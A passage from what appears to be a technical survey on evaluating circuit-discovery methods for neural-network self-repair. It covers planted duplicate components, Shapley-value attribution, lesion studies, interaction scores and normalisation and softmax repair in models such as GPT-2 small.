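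They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most of the circuits. This is a sensible way to find the parts that all valid circuits share, but it can miss duplicates. If three copies are interchangeable and each search keeps one at random, each copy appears in about a third of the circuits. After enough repetitions, a majority vote would discard all three and leave a circuit that doesn't work. To find duplicates, it is better to collect every edge that appears in any of the circuits and then test which edges can replace one another.

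### How to score a method on duplicates

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation should have to be unique. For a planted test, the answer depends on what the method is supposed to find. ACDC looks for a small faithful circuit, so a fair test of ACDC should accept either duplicate. If the answer key lists only the first copy, ACDC gets a bad score for returning the second. If the key requires both, ACDC can find at most half of the duplicates, or an eighth if there are eight. The key should therefore list each valid circuit as a separate answer, and the tester should compare the result with the nearest one.

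That rule is too lenient for testing corrections for self-repair. A method that returns only one copy misses the redundancy the correction is supposed to reveal, and single ablation with a greedy search can already find one copy. A correction should find all the copies and show that each can replace the others. A list of components is not enough, because the correct list is the same for an OR, an AND and an ADDER gate.

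One way to test for both is to check the method's prediction for every possible removal. Suppose a network has three interchangeable copies, c1, c2 and c3. There are eight sets of copies we could remove, including the empty set. The output survives seven of these removals and fails only when all three copies are gone. A method that finds nothing would predict that the output always survives, and would be right seven times out of eight. To avoid rewarding this, we can calculate accuracy separately for the removals that the output survives and those it doesn't, then average the two.

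| Answer | Share of copies found | Reports alternatives | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No components matter | 0 | no | 0.50 |
| c1 | ⅓ | no | 0.79 |
| c1 or c2 | ⅔ | yes | 0.93 |
| c1, c2 and c3, with no gate given | 1 | no | 0.57 if read as AND, 1 if read as OR |
| c1 or c2 or c3 | 1 | yes | 1 |

The prediction score gives partial credit for one copy and full credit only for the complete OR gate. It also works for AND gates and for mixtures of gates, so the tester doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of redundancy.

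This is close to the original definition of completeness. Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if it still behaves like the full model after we remove any given set of components from both. Chen and colleagues replaced this definition because nobody can test every set in a large model, and testing a sample gives unstable results. For ACDC's circuits in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation between runs was 1.6 with five sampled sets, compared with 0.13 for Chen and colleagues' measure. A planted network with eight copies has only 256 sets of copies to test, so the original definition is practical there.

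Like any other removal score, this one cannot distinguish network A from network B. A method meant to distinguish dormant backups from always-on duplicates should also predict what each component writes in the intact network.

A method should earn little credit just for reporting that more than one circuit is valid. Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits even in tiny networks without planted copies, so a method could give this warning every time and usually be right. Each network with a planted duplicate therefore needs a matching network with a single copy, like the one-copy versions in *ScrubID*, and the warning should count only if the method gives it for the duplicated network and not for the single-copy one.

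## Shapley values on networks with known wiring

Shapley values also draw on every possible removal, but they condense the results into one number per component. A network with ten components has only 1,024 sets to measure. InterpBench's model of indirect object identification has 24 heads and almost 17 million sets, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads and about 2 × 10⁴³. For large networks, researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of orders. Each sampled order works as follows:

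1. Shuffle the components and ablate all of them.
2. Restore them one at a time in the shuffled order, and record the output after each.
3. Credit each component with the change in output when it returned.

A component's estimated value is its average credit over the sampled orders. In network A, the order n, b, p gives b a credit of 1, and the order p, n, b gives p a credit of 1. Averaging just these two orders gives the exact values of ½ for p, ½ for b and 0 for n.

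In every order, the credits add up to the difference between the intact and the fully ablated output. A single order therefore gives the correct total, and only its division among the components is uncertain. The drawback is the number of evaluations. In GPT-2 small, each order takes 143 new evaluations, so 1,000 orders take 143,000, while conditional growth takes 283.

### Many copies, small shares

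As with the three interchangeable copies earlier, each of r interchangeable copies has a Shapley value of 1/r, the chance that it is restored first in a random order. With k sampled orders, the standard error of the estimate is √[(1/r)(1 − 1/r)/k]. For 9 copies and 100 orders, the estimate is about 0.11 with a standard error of 0.03.

The relative error is √[(r − 1)/k], so reducing it to 10% takes 100 orders for two copies and 800 for nine.

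In a noiseless planted network, these small values do not harm the ranking. An inert unit gets exactly 0 in every order, and the chance that any of the nine copies never comes first in 100 orders is about 1 in 14,000. In a trained model, however, almost every removal shifts the output a little. If these shifts are random with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest of 130 inert components would reach about 0.08 by chance after 100 orders, and we would expect about two of the nine copies to fall below it. If there were only two copies, their values of ½ would be well above 0.08. A planted test should therefore vary the number of copies and add some noise to reveal this weakness.

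### Lesion studies on small networks

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they tried to locate functions by lesioning, or ablating, parts of a nervous system. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a ten-neuron network by hand, with redundancy, feedback and a pair of neurons that together switch on another. They measured performance by the activity of neuron 10. Single lesions missed neurons 4, 5 and 6, which are redundant with one another or with other neurons. Correlating activity with performance also failed, giving a high score to neuron 9, which has no influence on performance.

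Their own method was a forerunner of the Shapley approach. It gives each neuron a number, adds up the numbers of the intact neurons, and passes the sum through a rising curve to predict performance. They fitted the numbers and the curve to 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations. The method identified all the important neurons, and its predictions correlated at 0.998 with measured performance on a test set.

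That success depends on the kind of redundancy. The earlier network with two duplicates of two parts each works if a1 and a2 are both present or b1 and b2 are. To predict that a1 and a2 succeed while a2 and b2 fail, the method must give a1 a larger number than b2. But b1 and b2 also succeed while a1 and b1 fail, which requires a larger number for b2 than for a1, so no set of numbers can satisfy both conditions.

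Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, replaced the fitted numbers with Shapley values and called the result multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They applied it to a neural model of how the lamprey controls its swimming, and to experiments that cooled parts of cats' brains to switch them off temporarily. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to artificial networks of up to 100 elements that control foraging agents.

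Biologists can rarely make every combination of lesions, so they often have to predict the missing results. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) had data on 31 of the 256 combinations for eight pairs of worm neurons. Their predictor explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on which chemical attracted the worms. But a predictor cannot learn about redundancy that its data don't reveal. For example, if three copies are interchangeable and experimenters never lesion all three together, every measured result is normal.

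Researchers can lesion an artificial network however they like. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the video game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They lesioned every neuron and every connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 orderings of the connections.

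In the single-lesion tests, removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections did no harm, but removing just the loop from the neuron to itself did more damage than any other single cut. Removing the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had almost no effect. In the Shapley analysis, neuron 0 had the highest value of any neuron. The loop had a high positive value, and the connection from neuron −4 had a large negative one.

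Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out why by examining the network's activity. Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". Neuron −4 excites it, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, neuron 0 takes over and the agent freezes. If the input from neuron −4 is also missing, neuron 0 no longer needs suppressing, and the agent keeps playing.

We can reduce this to the formula y = 1 − s(1 − l), where y is performance, s is the input from neuron −4, and l is the loop. Both s and l are 1 when intact and 0 when removed. Removing l alone lowers y from 1 to 0, but removing s, with or without l, leaves y at 1. The Shapley values are ½ for l and −½ for s, which match the signs of the measured values.

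Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions are biased. Single lesions do miss the interaction, but the Shapley value of s also has to be interpreted carefully. It is negative entirely because of networks without the loop. In the intact network, s does no net harm because the loop cancels its effect. The network was also evolved, so its mechanism was not known in advance. The mechanism Fakhar and Hilgetag found agrees with the Shapley values, which is encouraging, but they used those values to decide where to look for it.

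### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) extended the method to large deep-learning models, calculating values for all 17,216 filters (the units of an image network) in Inception-v3, which classifies photographs. An earlier shortcut treated the neurons of one layer as the model's inputs, but Ghorbani and Zou point out that this ignores interactions between layers. This shortcut would correct poorly for self-repair, because dormant backups are usually in later layers than their primaries.

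To reduce the computation, they added two shortcuts to the sampling of orders. They remove filters from the intact network in each sampled order, and once performance drops below a threshold, they stop and give the remaining filters no credit. They also keep a confidence interval for each filter and continue sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter, while theirs took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses this adaptive sampling.

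As a check, Ghorbani and Zou removed the highest-ranked filters together. Removing 10 lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. This is good evidence that the top filters matter, but it cannot show whether the method missed backups, because removing random filters that have backups could also leave accuracy unchanged.

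Both shortcuts make redundant components harder to find. One stops sampling a filter once it is clearly outside the top 100, and nine copies that share one credit are more likely to fall outside. The other, early stopping, can miss the credit because it goes to the last copy removed. With nine copies among 144 heads, only 13 or 14 other heads are left on average when the last copy is removed, and performance may already be below the stopping threshold. The copy then loses its credit for that removal order, though it loses little if the threshold is low and performance would not have recovered.

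Assuming that a dead network stays dead is riskier. In the Space Invaders network, removing the loop froze the agent, and then removing the input from neuron −4 revived it. If performance fell below the threshold when the agent froze, the shortened procedure would record the freeze but miss the recovery.

### One number for several mechanisms

Even exact Shapley values don't show how components work together. Each of four components gets ¼ whether they are copies and any one is enough, all four are necessary, or they form two copies of a two-part circuit.

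A Shapley value can also be 0 for a component that matters. To illustrate that the formula takes interactions into account, Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that help if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if only one is present. If performance is 1 with both or neither and 0 with only one, adding a neuron changes performance by −1 when it comes first and +1 when it comes second. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, the same as for an inert unit. Single ablation is the better test here because removing either neuron from the intact network reduces performance from 1 to 0.

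Signed scores for pairs partly solve the problem. They average the interaction between two components over different sets of the other components. Analysts usually read a positive score as synergy (the components need each other) and a negative score as redundancy. With only two components, the score is the negative of the excess from joint ablation.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, show where pair scores fail. Their example has three binary inputs, and the correct output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. They replace missing inputs with random bits, so the expected output is ½ unless all three real inputs are present, which means the whole effect belongs to the three together.

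Some pair scores, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, give every pair 0 and so miss this effect. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, spread it over the pairs. A pair's interaction is 0 when the third input is missing. When the third input is present, the interaction is +½ if the right answer is 1 and −½ if the right answer is 0. The average is +¼ or −¼, so the sign that should separate synergy from redundancy depends only on the right answer.

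Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers per component instead. Uniqueness is the smallest gain from adding the component to any set of the others. Redundancy is its gain when added alone, minus that smallest gain. Synergy is its largest gain, minus its gain alone. They measure gains as reductions in the model's error, but we can apply the same definitions to the outputs of our small networks:

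| Network | Shapley value | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B: either component is enough | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: average of two components | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| y = pb: both are necessary | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Works with both or neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Nine interchangeable copies | 0.11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two duplicates of two parts each | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three numbers distinguish the first three networks, and each of the nine copies gets a redundancy of 1, so adding copies no longer dilutes the score. But the two-part duplicates get no redundancy. Adding one part alone gains nothing, so there is nothing to subtract from, and the score is the same as if every part were essential. Aghilar and colleagues also define redundancy for a pair, as its strongest redundant interaction across all sets of the other parts. This measure detects the duplicates because,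 when a2 and b2 are present, either a1 or b1 is enough, so that pair gets a redundancy of 1.

### How strong is the evidence?

Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to networks like their three-input example, which contains no redundancy. The example proves that pair scores can misrepresent a three-way synergy, but it does not prove that they fail on backups in general.

They also trained small networks on tasks with known structure. On the three-input task, they report that their method recovered 411 times as much signal as the Shapley interaction index and 320 times as much as Shapley–Taylor. These ratios mean less than they seem to. The theorem predicts a score of 0 for Shapley–Taylor, so that ratio could be arbitrarily large. For the Shapley interaction index, it predicts a score of magnitude ¼, half the synergy of ½ that their method should find, so we would expect a ratio of about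 2. The reported ratio may be much larger because positive and negative scores cancelled when averaged over inputs.

A task with eight continuous inputs is more informative. On that task, the estimates correlated at 0.98 with the known uniqueness and at 0.91 with the known synergy of pairs. A test for backups would need the same comparison for redundancy.

In GPT-2 small, they measured all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the circuit for indirect object identification. They report averages of 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy between pairs of name movers, although they describe heads with the same role as mostly redundant. They also link the strongly negative uniqueness of head 9.6, a name mover, to backup name movers, but none of the ten heads is a backup. The clearest redundancy was between a duplicate-token head and an induction head, which both help detect the repeated name.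 This pair scored 0.23 for redundancy and 0 for synergy.

### Keeping more than the average

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the theory isn't limited to single components or pairs. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) describes the Shapley value as a rule for dividing the synergy of each set equally among its members. If either p or b is enough, each has a synergy of 1 alone and the pair has −1, so each ends up with 1 − ½ = ½. If both are necessary, each has 0 alone and the pair has 1, so each again gets ½. The two networks therefore have different synergies before the division, and higher-order indices keep more of that difference by reporting larger sets. A third-order index can assign the effect in the three-input example to all three inputs.

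Other Shapley-based methods also give more than one number. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) calculates separate values for synergy and redundancy between two inputs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) separates the two for correlated inputs by the sign of a covariance. These methods explain inputs, so applying them to components would need separate tests.

Larger sets soon become too numerous to test, since GPT-2 small has 487,344 triples of heads. With the samples already taken, we can instead sort a component's credits by how many components were present when it returned, before averaging them. A copy gets its credit when few others are present, and a component that needs partners gets it when many are. Recording the spread of the credits would also reveal the two neurons whose average is 0, since their credits are −1 and +1. This takes no extra evaluations,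 but each subgroup contains fewer samples, so its average is noisier.

A single Shapley value per component may be enough to shortlist possible backups. Joint ablation can then establish how the shortlisted components interact. The shortlist will still miss components whose positive and negative credits cancel, so it is worth checking the spread of each component's credits first.

### Networks that never occur in use

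A component is equally likely to take any place in a random order. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the effect of removing a head from the intact model has a weight of only 1/144 in that head's Shapley value. Half of the weight goes to the head's effect in networks that have lost at least half of the other heads.

*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* raises a similar concern, that perturbing a brain may produce a state that would not occur naturally. Ghorbani and Zou replace each removed filter's output with its average to preserve the usual level of activity. This keeps each filter's output plausible, but replacing thousands at once can still produce a combination of outputs that has never occurred in the network.

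Measures based on the smallest or largest gain are more exposed to this problem than Shapley values, because a single strange combination can determine the result. For example, the uniqueness of head 9.6 comes from the least favourable of 512 sets of the other nine heads.

We can test fewer unusual networks by computing Shapley values only for a small group of candidates and leaving the rest of the model intact. We cannot avoid such networks completely, because finding the last of nine copies means removing the other eight. The values also depend on which candidates we choose. For example, if b is outside the group, it always stays intact, and the value of p in network A is 0.

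This difficulty remains even when the wiring is known. SIIT trains a model to respond correctly to particular swaps, but not to most larger removals, so the model's behaviour after those removals is incidental. The intended circuit therefore doesn't determine the correct answer for a Shapley value that averages over them. A builder would have to train on those removals too, or restrict the calculation to sets for which the high-level model defines an output.

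None of these studies computed Shapley values on a transformer with planted backups. The compiled reversal model proposed earlier would be a good place to start because we already know its values should be ⅔ for the original head and ⅙ each for the second head and the gate. With seven inert components added, there would be only 1,024 sets to evaluate, so a tester could compute the exact values first and then see how many sampled orders it takes to recover them.

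## Self-repair in trained models that planted tests leave out

So far, every planted backup has been a separate component that supplies the answer when a primary fails. In GPT-2 small, such backups explain only about half of the repair. Gong and colleagues measured how much the model's attention heads directly favour the right name over the wrong one. Removing the three name movers took away 2.52 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.28. The contribution of the eight documented backups rose by 1.11 logits, and that of the other 133 heads together rose by 1.17.

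Two effects that don't require a backup may account for some of that 1.17. Heads that normally push against the right name probably contribute by pushing less after the removal, and layer normalisation may contribute by rescaling everything in the residual stream.

### Repair by normalisation

Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so layer normalisation divides it by a smaller factor and whatever remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda work out the result for a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so that no later component can react. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, the logit changes by

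(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

The same formula gives the change in one token's lead over another. Suppose the lead is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The lead changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so normalisation alone repaired 0.19 of the lost 0.5. With a slightly larger ratio, the first term exceeds the second, which is how zero-ablating a helpful head can raise the right token's logit.

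Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. S exceeded S′ on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across several models, they estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because the repair on a single token can be many times the direct effect, so they had to cap each token's share at 100% before averaging. They note that the 30% could partly reflect normalisation repairing the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens.

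None of the planted backups described earlier passes through layer normalisation. This makes the tests easier, because normalisation can make an ordinary component look like a backup. The earlier pair of components with perpendicular outputs of lengths 4 and 3, which normalisation rescaled to 0.8 and 0.6, shows how. Removing the smaller component changes the output from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0), a squared effect of 0.4. If the larger one has already been removed, removing the smaller one changes the output from (0, 1) to (0, 0), a squared effect of 1. The smaller component's conditional growth is therefore 0.6, even though it writes the same vector in both cases.

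If we hold the normalisation factor at its intact value of 5, the effect has size 0.36 in both cases and the growth is 0. Gong and colleagues applied this control to GPT-2 small by recording the factor at every normalisation step in the intact model and reusing these values in the ablated runs. The AUC of conditional growth for the documented backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about 0 to −0.030, compared with 0.062 for the backups. Normalisation had therefore partly obscured the difference between backups and other heads, rather than created it.

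The control is worth running on any trained model before we interpret growth as a sign of a backup. A builder could also test the control on a planted version of the two perpendicular components, for which the correct growth is 0. But growth that remains after freezing can have several causes.

### Neurons and heads that stop erasing

In one form of self-repair, a later component normally erases part of what a head writes, and stops when we ablate the head. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they traced it to single neurons in the last MLP layer. When they ablated a head just before that layer in Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired the most usually pushed against the correct token in the intact model and pushed less after the ablation. A few neurons can do much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet on more than 40% of the tokens tested, a single neuron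 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

But the neurons that do the repair vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer shift slightly in either direction and these shifts largely cancel. An answer key for this kind of repair would have to list different neurons for different inputs.

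Attention heads can erase too, through copy suppression, where a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier components already predict and that appears earlier in the text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described this in 2023. If the name movers in GPT-2 stop predicting "Mary", such a head suppresses "Mary" less, which restores some of the lost logit. According to Rushing and Nanda, copy suppression explains part of the backup behaviour in GPT-2.

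None of the planted tests described earlier contains an eraser, but one would be easy to build. Let e erase 0.7 of whatever the primary p writes, so that y = p − 0.7pe. For comparison, let b be a partial backup that supplies 0.7 of whatever p fails to write, so that y = p + 0.7(1 − p)b. We can calculate the scores as we did for networks A, B and C:

| Score | Partial backup b | Eraser e |
|---|---|---|
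| Single ablation of p | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Path-specific effect of p | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of p | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Excess of joint ablation over single effects | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Single ablation of b or e | 0 | −0.7 |
| Growth of b or e once p is gone | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Shapley value of b or e | 0.35 | −0.35 |

Every score for p is the same in the two networks, and so is the excess. Joint ablation therefore indicates redundancy for an eraser, even though an eraser can't replace anything. We have to look at the scores of b and e to tell the cases apart. Conditional growth ranks the eraser below an inert unit, which is right if we are looking for backups but wrong if we want every component responsible for the repair.

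A score that counts any change towards the right answer has the opposite problem. Gong and colleagues tested such a score in the ranking that imitated the original measurement of GPT-2's backups. The top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, which normally pushes against the right name. When it pushes less, the score counts that as a change towards the right name. Yet the ranking had an AUC of 0.971, higher than the 0.941 for conditional growth. A planted test would penalise this confusion if it included both backups and components like head 10.7, but it cannot detect the confusion with only backups and inert units.

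### Softmax repair inside an attention head

A head can also repair damage to its own attention, because the softmax turns its attention scores into weights that add up to 1. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which three positions have weights of ½, ½ and 0 and carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we ablate the first score, the softmax moves the first position's weight to the second, which carries the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if we ablate the first two scores together.

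Here the duplicates are two positions in the text, and the same head reads both, so no search for backup components can find anything. Ablating the head's whole output still shows its full effect. The earlier components that determine where the head attends lose importance instead.

The compiled x-proportion program contains this kind of repair by accident. On the input x, x, its head gives both positions a weight of ½, and `is_x` is 1 at both. Ablating either attention score leaves the answer at 1, while ablating both sends the attention to the start token and reduces the answer to 0. On the input x, a, ablating the first score lowers the answer from ½ to 0, because `is_x` is 0 at the other position. The earlier tests on this program removed components or the edges between them, so they did not measure this repair. A tester could ablate individual attention scores instead, and would know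 the right result for every input.

Gradients miss the redundancy too. Let sⱼ be the weight of position j and gⱼ the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient for the score of position j is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the positions with large weights have the same g, their terms are 0, and the other terms are small because their weights are small. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and g values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005.

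Edin and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature, only for the gradient calculation. The higher temperature makes the weights more equal. At their temperature of 2, the weights in this example become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, and the product rises to 0.031, ignoring a constant factor that is the same for every position. The larger gradient is meant to approximate the effect of changing several scores together.

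Their full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also treats the normalisation factor as a constant when computing gradients, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, to prevent double counting. If the quantities are 4x and 5x and x is 3, removing x lowers their product by 180, but the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 360.

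Edin and colleagues found softmax repair in every input they checked, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on cutoffs they chose only to get a countable set of cases. In those cases, ablating the two largest scores together did more damage than the total from ablating each one separately, and the corrected gradient matched the joint damage better than the ordinary gradient did.

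GIM also did well on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuit-finding methods on trained models. The main score compares the circuits' average performance across different sizes with the full model's performance. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best other method that had results for every model and task. Scores above 1 mean that the circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did, so a method can raise its score by leaving out components that reduce support for that answer, such as erasers. On another measure, which ignored the signs of the component scores, GIM was only about as good as existing methods.

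The benchmark therefore does not test whether a method has corrected for self-repair. On GPT-2's indirect object task, where researchers have documented backups, ablating one edge at a time scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24. The softmax correction also seems to be the least important part of GIM. Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's changes in turn on a related problem, ranking input tokens by importance. In one question-answering test with Gemma-2 2B, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax correction, to 0.37 without the fixed normalisation factor, and to 0.09 without the halving. A compiled model with known softmax repair would test the correction much more directly.

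### Different ablations and different inputs

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller and colleagues, 2024) argues that scores of how well a circuit reproduces a model are fragile. Gong and colleagues cite it on how the ablation method influences results. The presence gate proposed for the compiled reversal program was an extreme case of this influence, because it opened only after zero ablation.

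The backups in GPT-2 small are less selective. The AUC of conditional growth was 0.941 with zero ablation, 0.974 with mean ablation, 0.961 with resample ablation, and 0.963 with random values of matching mean and spread. A presence gate is therefore a poor model of these backups. But Gong and colleagues drew each resampled output from a random position in their prompts, so few replacements would have carried a competing name. Their result does not show how the backups respond when the name movers write the wrong name, which was the hard case for the comparison gate.

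They also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter. Each step increased the size of the backups' outputs by about 4% of its original value, for a total increase of 15% when the name movers were completely off. The presence gate would have stayed shut until its primary had lost half its output. A more realistic planted backup would start to respond as soon as its primary weakens.

Planted backups should also be less dormant. In GPT-2, ablating a documented backup lowered the correct name's lead by an average of 0.05 with the name movers intact and 0.10 without them. The contrast is much sharper in a simulation that Gong and colleagues ran with 100 planted backups and 100 inert units, where each backup's strength rises about tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.42, when the primaries disappear. Conditional growth had an AUC of 0.90 at the simulation's standard noise level, but only 0.63 when they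 roughly tripled the noise. The simulated components are just patterns of output changes, without layers, tokens or normalisation, so the simulation shows how well a method handles dormancy and noise but not the other mechanisms in this section.

Self-repair also varies from token to token. For some heads that Rushing and Nanda examined in Pythia-410M, including one with a substantial direct effect, the direct effect hardly predicted the damage from ablation. The backups in networks A and B, by contrast, restore everything on every input. A dormant backup that restored the whole answer on half of the inputs and nothing on the rest would have an average growth of ½. A backup that restored about 70% of the answer on every input would have about the same average, since 0.7² is about ½. A test that included both would show which methods keep enough detail to distinguish them.

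### Backups or heads with overlapping jobs?

Planted backups are built to serve as backups, but Rushing and Nanda doubt that GPT-2's backups exist for that purpose. They suggest that the residual stream may hold a draft of the model's prediction, which each layer corrects a little further. For example, several heads might be able to move a name. The earliest one moves it and writes a signal that this has been done, which stops the later heads from moving it too. If we ablate the earliest head, that signal is missing, and a later head moves the name.

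They tested this by giving the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to move names. They also found heads in larger models that respond to their own output. When they added the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into its input, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added, as we would expect if the output also signals that the task is complete. But they describe the idea as speculative and give evidence against it. For example, they had the impression that models do not repair the loss of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

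Gong and colleagues identified several backups without removing anything, which is further evidence that the jobs overlap. They searched GPT-2 small for heads that attend to the right name and copy what they attend to. The three of these heads with the largest direct contributions were the known name movers. Of the five weak contributors they classed as dormant, three were documented backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. After the name movers were removed, these five did more of the repair than matched control heads. This doesn't contradict the proof that intact-state scores can miss a dormant backup, because those scores don't use a head's attention pattern.

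If jobs overlap, "backup" describes a component's role on a particular input. Suppose b does the task itself on a quarter of the inputs and backs up p on the rest. The average size of its effect is ¼ in the intact network and 1 once p is removed, so its growth is ¾. On the inputs where b does the task itself, its growth is 0 and it should be labeled "primary". A builder who wants to imitate GPT-2 should therefore label the components separately for each type of input. If b had only one label, a method that correctly identified both roles would be marked wrong on one of them.

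Beyond the documented backups, growth is also a weak guide to which heads carry out repairs. Gong and colleagues removed heads with four different functions, then held each remaining head at its output from the intact model to see how much repair was lost. The rank correlation between growth and lost repair was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. A method that does well on a planted dormant backup can therefore still miss much of the repair in a trained model.

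### Changing redundancy through training

Another option is to train two models that differ only in something expected to affect redundancy. Kerce (2026) does this in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*. One model makes a prediction after every layer, and training penalises the errors in all of these predictions, with more weight on later layers. This is meant to make each layer contribute by itself and so discourage redundant paths. The control model has the same architecture and data but, like most language models, learns only from the errors in its final prediction. Both models have an unusual architecture, with a frozen stream for the identity of each token and an adjustable gate on every head.

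Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads in the last of the six layers. On a capitalisation task, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 11.4 percentage points in the specially trained model and 2.1 in the control. On a task about the gender of pronouns, it fell by 2.0 and 0.3 points. These tests had only 8 and 16 cases. On 50 harder pronoun puzzles, zeroing the heads raised the probability by 1.15 and 0.05 points, which Kerce reports as a 23-fold difference. But with standard deviations of 6.32 and 0.63, the standard errors are about 0.89 and 0.09, so neither average is clearly different from zero. The tenfold difference in spread is better evidence that the training made individual predictions more sensitive to the loss of these heads.

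This sensitivity does not show that the training removed dormant backups. No attention layer comes after the ablated heads, so no later head could have taken over in the control. The control may have had always-on duplicates, its last MLP layer or normalisation may have compensated, or the heads may have done less. Kerce also lists the same head numbers for both models, but separately trained models may use different heads for the same job. Joint ablations in both models would show whether the excess of the joint effect over the single effects had changed. Because an eraser also produces such an excess, the test would have to include the scores of the individual components.

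With a matched pair, we can at best know which model should have more redundancy, not where it is. A builder could narrow this down by switching off one chosen head at random times during training. Training would then favor a replacement for that head, and a correction should reveal more redundancy around it than around the same head in a control model. The builder would know the primary head and the type of ablation in advance, but would still have to identify which components had become the replacement.
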